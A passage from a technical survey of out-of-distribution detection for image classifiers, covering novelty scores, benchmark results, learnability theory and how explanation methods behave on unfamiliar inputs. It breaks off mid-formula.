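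More recent work mostly agrees that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals. *DAVIS* (2026) compared the average, spread and maximum of network activations, and found all three higher for familiar images for most features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports exceptions that violate basic assumptions of detectors that rely on feature-vector length. It also shows that a weak signal can mislead other detectors. When the experimenters halved the length of the unfamiliar inputs' feature vectors, a detector that scores novelty by distance from the known classes classified all of these inputs as familiar.

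The constant answer a network falls back on depends on what engineers trained it to output. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict a reward for each action: 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always choosing the same label earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$, while abstaining earns 0, so the constant answer favours abstaining. These networks abstained more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it outputs a label even when the input has had almost no effect.

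### How both results can be true

The last step of the computation shows why the two findings don't contradict each other. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of input $x$, and let $w$ and $b$ be the weights and biases of the final layer. Then

$$z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}} = (w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot \phi(x) + (b_{\text{cat}} - b_{\text{dog}}).$$

Multiplying an input by a large enough factor makes its features grow, so the term that depends on them outweighs the biases and the network's confidence rises. An unusual picture of ordinary brightness tends to have weak features, so the biases have more influence on the decision.

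Suppose the biases alone give "cat" a probability of 60%, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 between its score and the other label's. A familiar photograph of a cat might add 3 to that difference, raising the probability to 97%. An unfamiliar photograph of an airplane might add only 0.3, for a probability of 67%. If someone multiplied the airplane's pixel values until the photograph added 30, the network would give "cat" a probability of almost 100%.

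Rocha and colleagues also conclude that each result is correct in its own setting, but part of their explanation doesn't work for classifiers. They say the outputs cannot grow without limit because softmax keeps them between 0 and 1. This is true, but the theorem of Hein and colleagues is about softmax probabilities, and the logits behind them can still grow. Rocha and colleagues also mention normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers inside many networks and may well prevent the kind of growth that the theorem describes. But the drift towards a constant answer doesn't require these layers, because Kang and colleagues saw the signal weaken in networks with and without them.

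If the network labels the unscaled airplane "cat", the main reason is that the training set contained more cats. One way to check this is to give the network several unrelated, unfamiliar pictures. If they all get "cat" with similar probabilities, the label depends little on the picture.

### Missing features and new ones

The signal could be weak because the airplane lacks the patterns that usually raise the logits for "cat" and "dog", or because it contains new patterns that lower them. Some detectors flag an input when its highest logit is low. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that these detectors succeed mainly because familiar features are absent, and that the presence of new features plays little part. The airplane has no fur or pointed ears, so the units that respond to those features activate only weakly. Its wings may have almost no effect, because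 training on pets would not have led the network to develop a unit that responds to wings.

Researchers trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of its internal features each image activated above a threshold of 1. On average, images from the training classes activated about ten features, and images from the other four classes activated about six.

In a second experiment, Dietterich and Guyer examined which features were missing. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, birds and boats, and tested it on seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. They blurred the object in each familiar picture, but not the background. If a feature became less active, they counted it as responding to the presence of the object. For each new picture, they then calculated how much each feature had lowered the highest logit, compared with the average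 for familiar pictures of the predicted class.

In the new picture with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and lower the logit when active, accounted for another 1.1, while features that respond to the object but lower the logit accounted for only 0.13. Across all 857 new pictures, differences in the score came almost entirely from the features that normally raise the logit. These features were even more active than usual in the new pictures that best matched the network's detectors. This overlap between old and new classes limits what a novelty score can detect.

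This is good evidence that missing features matter, but it doesn't completely rule out a role for new ones, because the breakdown leaves out features that blurring barely changed. For example, blurring dogs would not reveal a feature that responds to boats but not to dogs, and that lowers the logit for "dog" when it responds to a car.

Dietterich and Guyer also used the hypothesis to predict that hiding a familiar object would make it look new, and they confirmed this by blurring the familiar objects in pictures. The AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one, fell from 67% to 54%, where 50% is chance. They expected training on more classes to improve detection, because the network would learn more varied features. Adding 80 classes to a network that had 10 raised the AUROC from 76% to 89%, although new objects still activated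 fewer features than familiar ones.

The paper compares this limitation to a 1970 experiment in which a kitten raised among vertical lines chased a rod held upright but ignored it when it was held horizontally. The paper also notes that checking for a low top logit would miss an airplane pictured beside a dog, because the dog activates all the usual features.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, object to relying on familiarity alone because an unfamiliar object can have many familiar features, and the network's features may not capture what makes it different. In one of their examples, a detector that treats rockets as normal misses some airplanes because the two produce similar features.

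To address this, they look for novelty in the input itself. They use a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given input reduces to a single linear function. That function shows which parts of the input contributed to the output, and they treat whatever it leaves unexplained as possibly new. Adding this measure to a familiarity score reduced the number of missed anomalies by up to 40%. When dogs were the normal class and wolves were often the closest unfamiliar class, the detection score rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When trucks were the normal class and pickup trucks the unfamiliar one, the score stayed at 0.83.

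These results only partly challenge the hypothesis. If detectors miss objects whose new features leave no trace in the network's final vector, Dietterich and Guyer were right about how those detectors work. They also suggested that this limitation is inherent in training without examples of the new classes. Sivaprasad and Fritz give some reason to doubt that, because comparing the input with what the network used recovers part of the missing information. However, they used networks that recognised one normal class at a time, and they calculated the 40% with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. The gain could be smaller for an ordinary classifier with many labels.

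When the cat-dog classifier labels an airplane "dog", examining the classifier's features can show at most which doglike patterns the airplane activated. The wings, which a person would use to recognize the airplane, may have had no effect on the label.

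## How novelty is scored, and what the scores miss

The cat-dog classifier labels even an airplane as a cat or a dog, so engineers who want a warning about unfamiliar inputs have to add a detector. The detector gives each input a novelty score, which is meant to rise as the input becomes less like the training data, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Most detectors calculate the score from numbers the trained network already produces, so engineers can add one without retraining the classifier.

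### From a score to a flag

The threshold usually comes from familiar inputs. With 1,000 test photographs of pets, engineers might pick the value that 950 of them stay below. The detector then accepts 95% of familiar photographs and wrongly flags 5%. Setting the threshold this way takes no unfamiliar pictures, but finding out what the detector misses does. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar at this threshold. If 300 of 1,000 airplanes score below it, FPR95 is 30%. (The letters stand for "false positive rate", because most papers count "familiar" as the positive answer.)

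AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input outscores a random familiar one, needs no threshold. With ties counting half, it is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr[s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x_{\text{out}}) = s(x_{\text{in}})].$$

Suppose four pets score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two airplanes score 4 and 7. The airplane has the higher score in seven of the eight pet-airplane pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

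A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 96% corresponds to an FPR95 of about 20%, meaning that the detector misses about one unfamiliar input in five. Neither measure gives the share of flags that are false alarms, which also depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

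### Scores from the logits

The simplest score uses the classifier's confidence, which papers on detection call the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. As a novelty score it is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_j\, p(y=j \mid x).$$

The reasoning is that a network should spread its probability over several labels when it has seen nothing like the input. Kang and colleagues measured a drift towards a constant answer, which gives this some support. But the reasoning fails when a network labels an airplane "dog" with 97% confidence.

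MSP also ignores the overall level of the logits, which the energy score keeps:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k).$$

A classifier with three labels might give one input the logits (6, 2, 1) and another the logits (3, −1, −2). The differences between logits are the same, so both inputs get a confidence of 97.6%, and MSP gives them the same novelty score. The exponentials of the logits add up to about 413.5 for the first input and 20.6 for the second, which gives energies of about −6.02 and −3.02. The second input has the higher energy and therefore counts as more novel.

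The confidence and energy scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives $E(x) = \log p_{\max} - z_{\max}$, where $p_{\max}$ is the confidence and $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit. When confidence is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, so the energy is almost exactly the negative of the highest logit. Dietterich and Guyer found that this logit tends to fall when familiar features are missing, which is a good reason to expect the energy score to work. But it isn't guaranteed to work, because training does not fix the level of the logits.

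### Distances in feature space

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training examples. For the Mahalanobis distance, engineers calculate the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features spread around their class averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class, measured relative to that spread:

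$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose features within a class have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two directions are uncorrelated. An input 3 units from the class average in the wide direction scores $(3/3)^2 = 1$, which is unremarkable, while an input 3 units away in the narrow direction scores $(3/1)^2 = 9$. The formula treats each class as a single cloud around its average, and all the clouds as having the same shape.

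Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about shape. It is the distance from the input's features to those of the $k$-th closest training example, $x_{(k)}$:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert.$$

Nearest-neighbor scoring suits a class that forms several separate groups, such as kittens and adult cats, whose average might lie in the empty space between them. But the detector has to store the features of many training examples. Using a $k$ above 1 protects against stray examples. If the training photographs accidentally included one airplane, a detector with $k=1$ would treat every similar airplane as familiar.

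### Disagreement and density

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train on the same task from different random starting values. On familiar inputs the training labels push the networks towards the same answer, and elsewhere nothing forces them to agree. If $M$ networks give the probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_M$, one measure of their disagreement is

$$D(x) = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

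where the entropy $H$ is 0 for a certain answer and largest for equal probabilities. If one network gives "cat" 90% and another gives "dog" 90%, their average is 50–50 and $D$ is about 0.37. If both give 50–50, the average is the same but $D$ is 0. The score can therefore separate a photograph of a cat beside a dog, where every network hesitates, from a picture on which the networks make different confident guesses. It is also 0 when every network gives the airplane "dog" with 97% confidence.

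Density models follow Bishop's idea of estimating the distribution of the inputs. Engineers fit a model $\hat p(x)$ to the training inputs, without the labels, and score an input's novelty as $-\log \hat p(x)$. Other methods measure how much an input would have to change to look familiar, which also explains why it was flagged as novel.

### How well the scores work in 2026

Tests of these scores on ImageNet classifiers usually divide unfamiliar pictures into near and far, based on how closely their content resembles the known classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) lists the SSB-hard and NINCO collections as near, and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far. Li and colleagues also count ImageNet-OOD as near.

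*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 detectors on EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight ImageNet classifiers tested. The table gives the best result any detector achieved on each collection.

| Unfamiliar pictures | Group | Best FPR95 | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | Far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | Far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
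| NINCO | Near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Near | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Near | 65.0% | 84.2% |

The collection in the bottom row is new. Earlier annotators re-examined ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures and could not match 2,597 of them to any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues had people check each of these and kept the 655 that clearly show something else, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray". More than half show something closely related to the class on the original label. People mislabeled these pictures when ImageNet was new, and the best detector still accepts about two in three of them as familiar. With 655 pictures, the sampling error on that rate is below four percentage points.

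A deployed detector will probably do worse than the table suggests, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each collection after seeing its results. EVA02-L had also trained on ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplies the pictures in ImageNet-OOD, so some of those pictures may have been familiar to it. The scores can also make a detector look worse than it is, because several older collections contain objects from the 1,000 known classes, and correctly accepting such a picture worsens the score. This contamination may explain why Textures looks harder than NINCO. On the cleaned parts of 11 older collections combined, the best FPR95 was 12.2%.

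No score is best on every dataset. For ResNet-50, an older network, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports average AUROCs on far out-of-distribution images of 89.5% for energy, 85.2% for MSP and 74.3% for Mahalanobis distance. Yet Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on Textures, 89.8% to 82.4%, and lost to it on iNaturalist, 63.7% to 88.4%. On EVA02-L, a version of Mahalanobis distance that first rescales every feature vector to length 1 had the lowest FPR95 on seven of the 15 datasets in Rozumnyi and colleagues' comparison, while MSP was not the best on any.

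Far pictures are not always easier to detect than near ones. *AOE* (2026) reports that MSP's AUROC rises from 88.0% on near pictures to 90.7% on far ones for CIFAR-10 classifiers, but falls from 80.3% to 77.8% for CIFAR-100 classifiers. Improvements can also be uneven across test sets. A method in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) greatly improved results on far pictures, especially Textures, but consistently worsened them on SSB-hard. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, reached an AUROC of 96.7% on Textures and 84.2% on NINCO.

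### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that better scores of this kind cannot solve the problem, because they don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance in feature space measures how atypical the input's features are, and a score from the logits measures the network's uncertainty about which known label to choose. Training a classifier only to separate known classes does not require it to learn to recognize inputs from a different distribution.

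Their clearest example is a network they trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks. It labelled 95% of test pictures from those classes correctly. They then showed it dogs. The network had not needed any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs to separate cats from vehicles, and the two animals' features overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

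*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a related theoretical argument. Knowing that a picture is an X-ray doesn't help to decide which disease it shows, and the paper claims to prove that a network trained only on X-rays discards that information entirely. The proof assumes that training compresses each input down to what the labels require, but in real networks this compression is only partial.

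Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to find out how much information the features of real networks retain. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs using labelled examples of both, which no ordinary detector has. They built oracles for four ImageNet networks and tested them on new pictures from the same collections. Even the oracles made errors on the harder collections. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the same features, which is slightly too strong because a curved boundary might separate inputs that a linear one cannot.

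Ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features. A feature vector has hundreds of dimensions or more, but only a few distinguish a given kind of unfamiliar picture, and the rest add noise to the distance. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to familiar and unfamiliar features together. They tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions and used whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing directions this way requires the unfamiliar pictures, and directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made detection of Textures and iNaturalist worse.

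Scores computed from the logits are affected by the overlap in features and add errors of their own. Familiar photographs that fit several labels make a network uncertain, so MSP and similar scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD pictures with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In another experiment, a small network that had learned to tell cars from trucks was about as confident when it labelled dogs "truck" as when it labelled real trucks. MSP's FPR95 averaged 66.5% across 14 ImageNet networks and three collections of unfamiliar pictures.

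The same problem appears with text. A language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another was correct on 96% of familiar examples. When Li and colleagues tested it on sentence pairs built from image captions, four scores computed from its logits each had an FPR95 of at least 95%. A detector that flagged 5% of all inputs at random would do at least as well.

### How far the critique reaches

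The scores can be useful even though they measure novelty indirectly. Li and colleagues accept that they sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and an FPR95 of 1.2% on pictures of plants is very good. The disagreement is over what to expect when nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will turn up. A detector that catches plants but accepts a Denison barb may be fine in one application and useless in another.

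Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, test more carefully what an oracle learns. They too fitted linear classifiers to the features of familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They trained one set of classifiers on part of an unfamiliar collection and tested it on the rest. They trained the other set on different unfamiliar collections from the one used for testing. For 11 ImageNet networks, the average AUROC was 98.9% when training and testing used the same unfamiliar collection and 91.7% when the test collection was new. A score that used no unfamiliar pictures reached 89.1%, so most of the oracle's apparent advantage came from recognising a particular collection. With CIFAR-100 networks, the AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% of the score that used no unfamiliar pictures.

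This supports Li and colleagues' claim that the useful directions differ from one kind of unfamiliar input to the next. It also means that a better general-purpose detector could not close most of the gap between an ordinary detector and the oracle, because the oracle has learned what one collection looks like. Still, an AUROC of 98.9% means that broad ImageNet networks keep a great deal of information about unfamiliar pictures. Total overlap, as with the cats and dogs, seems more likely when a network has learned only a few classes.

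Rozumnyi and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that match pictures to words. They gave these models names of objects outside ImageNet's classes, so that a picture closer to one of those names than to any known class would score as unfamiliar. The average FPR95 on their 655 pictures was 58.6% with names suggested by a language model, but 13.8% with the correct names of the 522 things in the pictures. The models could therefore recognise most of the unfamiliar objects when given the correct names.

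A faulty test can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found such a fault by accident while auditing a detector on scanned documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, far below chance, because the test treated memos as unfamiliar although the network had trained on them. After he removed memos from the training data, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Such faults don't explain poor results in general. He checked 24 standard pairings of familiar and unfamiliar collections for signs of the same fault, and only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 triggered the check. He considers that pairing hard rather than contaminated.

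In Balachandran's correctly built tests, a classifier trained on labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no ordinary detector matched it. He considers this gap the same one that Li and colleagues found. Lee and Kang's objection applies here too, since the classifier learned from the same kind of input it then had to detect.

### Attempts to repair the scores

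If the trouble is that the network has never seen anything unfamiliar, engineers can show it some examples. In outlier exposure, they add a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\,[\ell(f(x), y)] \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\,[\ell(f(x'), u)],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss, $u$ gives every label the same probability and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. The network learns to be unsure about the outliers. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, it became better at detecting most collections of new classes, though not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers it had trained on. The cost was high. On pictures of known classes from other sources or with added noise and blur, accuracy fell by more than 10%. Teaching a classifier to be unsure about anything strange can also make it worse at labelling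 a drawing of a cat.

Adding MSP to Mahalanobis distance, after putting both on the same scale, improved detection of Textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, so neither score can make up for the other's failure to distinguish them.

Ensembles and related Bayesian methods aim to capture epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which parameters are right. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs can still appear. To test this, they held a network's features fixed and estimated a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer. With more training data, the distribution narrowed and the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, approaching the performance of a single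 network.

This objection seems strongest for methods that vary only the last layer. Even plentiful familiar data constrain a large network only on similar inputs, so members of an ensemble could agree about every pet and still disagree about airplanes. But they aren't guaranteed to disagree, because networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistake.

Larger networks with more varied training data are the most promising fix. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of MSP was 77.4% for ResNet-50 and 56.2% for the largest model Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on internet-scale data. But progress was slow, and even with that model's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than five percentage points short of perfect. Scale can also help simply because the training data includes the source of the test images. Among 54 networks, the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD jumped for those trained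 on ImageNet-21k, from which the benchmark's images were taken.

### Why a density model doesn't settle it

A model of the inputs themselves looks like a more principled solution, since it estimates how likely the training distribution is to produce an input. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x)},$$

and a density model supplies only the denominator. A low $p(x)$ is weak evidence of novelty if unfamiliar inputs are even less likely to look like $x$.

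Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model for the familiar inputs is centred at 0, so it scores novelty by distance from 0 and has an AUROC of about 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, scores larger numbers as more novel and has an AUROC of 92.1%. If the unfamiliar inputs instead had a mean of −2, the correct model would still score 85.5%, but the wrong one would fall to 7.9%. The best score therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which can't be determined from the familiar data.

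A good density model can also capture irrelevant differences. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, with 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog. If the model learns the frequency of each breed, it gives an average dog breed one hundredth of the probability of an average cat breed. Dogs then score as far more novel than cats, which doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs such as airplanes.

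Experiments with larger models support this. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of an ImageNet network, and as they deliberately worsened its fit, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. They also tested a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The model was trained on ImageNet, and they used its training loss as the novelty score. The score worked fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, because the model was often good at restoring noisy textures absent from its training data.

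Another option is to look for atypical inputs instead of improbable ones. Nearly all draws from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, even though the density is highest at the origin. A vector of zeros is therefore very atypical in its length, but typical in the average of its coordinates, which is near zero for almost every draw. Someone has to choose which property matters, and that choice again depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like.

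Li and colleagues recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is hard by their own argument, because any such estimate needs assumptions about $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})$.

### What a detector can learn from familiar data

Learning theory gives this difficulty a precise form. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) suppose that a share $\alpha$ of future inputs will be unfamiliar. Leaving aside how well it labels the familiar inputs, a detector $h$ has an expected error of

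$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\, R^{\text{out}}(h),$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its rate of false alarms and $R^{\text{out}}$ is its rate of missed unfamiliar inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given only familiar examples, gets as close as one likes to the lowest achievable error as the examples increase. It has to do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

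When the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a detector generally cannot achieve the lowest possible error for every proportion $\alpha$ of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the training photographs include huskies, wolves are unfamiliar, and some photographs could equally well show either. The detector should accept such a photograph if wolves are rare and flag it if they are common, but the training data contain no information about how common wolves will be. If the two distributions are identical, always accepting gives an error of $\alpha$ and always flagging gives $1-\alpha$. The lowest achievable error is the smaller of the two, and no single rule reaches it for every $\alpha$.

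Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the two distributions don't overlap. This holds if the available detectors have limited flexibility but can flag any given input, and if there is no limit on how many inputs they can accept. But detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to separate distributions that don't overlap if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet that condition, though there are so many possible pictures that the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data. Detection is also learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to AUROC, so those results don't depend on having to choose a threshold. They advise against expecting any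 one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Their definition lets the number of examples needed depend on the familiar distribution, instead of requiring one number that works for every familiar distribution. Detection is still impossible in general if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions merely don't overlap, but it becomes learnable if a gap wider than some known distance $\tau$ always separates them.

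Their algorithm for this case accepts only inputs that could not be unfamiliar, given the examples so far. Every unfamiliar input lies more than $\tau$ from every familiar one, so the algorithm accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flags the rest. This is the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ and a threshold of $\tau$. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. The dog of an unusual breed would trigger a false alarm until a similar dog appeared in the training data.

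The guarantee depends entirely on the gap. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks had no gap between cats and dogs in its features, and more pictures of cats would not have created one. So whether a detector can work depends on the features as well as the inputs.

### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Some researchers argue that the practical aim should be to detect wrong labels, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Detecting unfamiliar inputs can give quite different results. Suppose the cat-dog classifier receives 900 photographs of pets and gets 98% right, 80 drawings of pets and gets 90% right, and 20 pictures of airplanes. It makes 18 errors on the photographs, 8 on the drawings and 20 on the airplanes, or 46 in total. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 100 drawings and airplanes. It would catch 28 errors, miss the 18 among the photographs and flag 72 drawings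 that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Novelty benchmarks can penalise useful warnings. A detector that flags a misclassified photograph of a dog lowers its score because the photograph is familiar, although a user would want the warning. Averaging over all familiar inputs hides this. *One Model, Many Behaviors* compares unfamiliar inputs with correctly classified familiar inputs and, separately, with misclassified ones.

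For the airplane, the two aims coincide, since any label is an error. The classifier may be confident in its label anyway, so an error detector still needs some way to recognise unfamiliar inputs. An error detector should not flag the correctly labelled drawing of a cat, which is reasonable if the user only wants the label. But a user who also wants to know why the classifier chose "cat" may need to be told that the picture is unfamiliar.

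## What explanation methods show when the input is unfamiliar

Most explanation methods, like the classifier itself, return an output for every input. If the cat-dog classifier labels an airplane "dog", Grad-CAM will compute a heat map from the "dog" logit, using the same formula it would use for a picture that resembles the training data.

### Heat maps that look normal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether feature attributions can reveal several kinds of fault, including inputs from a different source than the training data. For each picture they used from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, they computed attributions with a network trained on clothing and with networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. The digit network has no label for a shirt, just as the cat-dog classifier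 has no label for an airplane.

To measure how alike two maps look, they used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures and was almost exactly 0 for random maps in another of their experiments. They also calculated a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance and is close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The table compares the clothing network with the digit network, using averages over 190 clothing pictures.

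| Attribution method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.70 | 0.0013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −0.003 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.0009 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.41 | 0.03 |

Plain gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The two networks' gradient maps looked fairly similar, but their pixel rankings were unrelated. The bird-dog network gave almost the same result (0.70 and 0.0012). Someone who sees the outline of a shirt in the digit network's map could easily take it for a normal explanation.

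Some methods did produce related rankings, and these exceptions suggest part of the reason the others did not. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the picture. Squaring its scores raised the rank correlation from about 0 to 0.37. Squaring removes the signs of the scores but keeps the order of their sizes. So the two networks probably depended to some extent on the same pixels, but differed in whether brightening a given pixel would raise or lower the output. A heat map that shows only the size of each score does not show this difference.

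Guided Backpropagation, which alters how gradients pass back through ReLU units, had the highest rank correlation in the table, but this is not evidence that it explains the network well. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights in the upper layers of an ImageNet network, the method's maps hardly changed. If a map barely depends on those layers, a user can't learn much from it about why the network chose a label.

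Heat map software can add to the problem because it often rescales each map so that the highest score gets the brightest colour. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker signals, so an airplane might add only a tenth as much as a cat to the difference between the two logits. Several attribution methods divide this kind of total among the pixels, but after rescaling, the two maps look equally vivid. Printing the total next to each map would show the difference, but it wouldn't help when an airplane happens to produce a strong signal.

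### What people relied on instead

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 54 people recruited through a university mailing list. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how ready the classifier was to be sold.

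The classifier could label only ten dog breeds. To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers used images of other breeds, so every predicted label was wrong. Participants did not recommend the classifier, mainly because of the wrong labels rather than the heat maps. The choice among three attribution methods for producing the maps made no statistically significant difference.

The participants reached the right conclusion only because they could check the labels themselves, since anyone can see that an airplane is not a dog. A heat map would matter more to someone who can't easily check the label, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would still rely on the labels in a task they know nothing about. The participants saw only dogs, so the study also doesn't show whether people would notice anything odd in the clothing maps.

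The paper's tests are also limited to standard supervised training and concentrate on feature attributions. In small trials, two other kinds of explanation looked promising for some faults. One traces a decision to influential training examples, and the other measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that people can name. Adebayo and colleagues caution that both need much more testing.

Heat maps did help participants spot one fault, in a classifier the researchers had trained on pictures where each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, its median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a sound classifier. Most participants said the map did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, although some still recommended the classifier.

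### Explanations that create unfamiliar inputs

Many methods explain a label by removing parts of the input, which can make even an ordinary photograph unfamiliar to the classifier. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the confidence falls. LIME hides many random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which also requires running the classifier on partly replaced inputs. A photograph of a cat with a dozen grey patches is unlike the training images, so these explanations depend on how the classifier handles unfamiliar inputs.

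*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example that applies to the cat-dog classifier. Suppose the classifier tends to label any picture with many scattered black pixels "dog". If the explanation method blacks out parts of a dog photograph, the black pixels may keep the label at "dog", and the removed parts will seem unimportant. The paper also describes how an attacker can exploit this by training a second model that differs from the original only on unrealistic inputs. This can change the explanations without changing the predictions on real data.

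Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that when someone replaces parts of the input to a single trained model and the output changes, the replacement is clearly the cause. They therefore don't think the real difficulty with such methods is the common complaint that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because information disappeared or because the altered input looked strange.

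Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Training does little to determine the output for a masked input, so that output depends heavily on the random starting weights and the designers' settings. They imagine a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain its output for "wonderful", the method replaces the word with a blank placeholder. Every other word would be replaced by the same placeholder, which the model never saw in training on this task, so every explanation depends on the model's arbitrary output for that placeholder.

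### Two models that agree on all the data

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. For a classifier, the players are the $n$ input features and the earnings are the output. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in the set $S$ are known, the value of feature $i$ is

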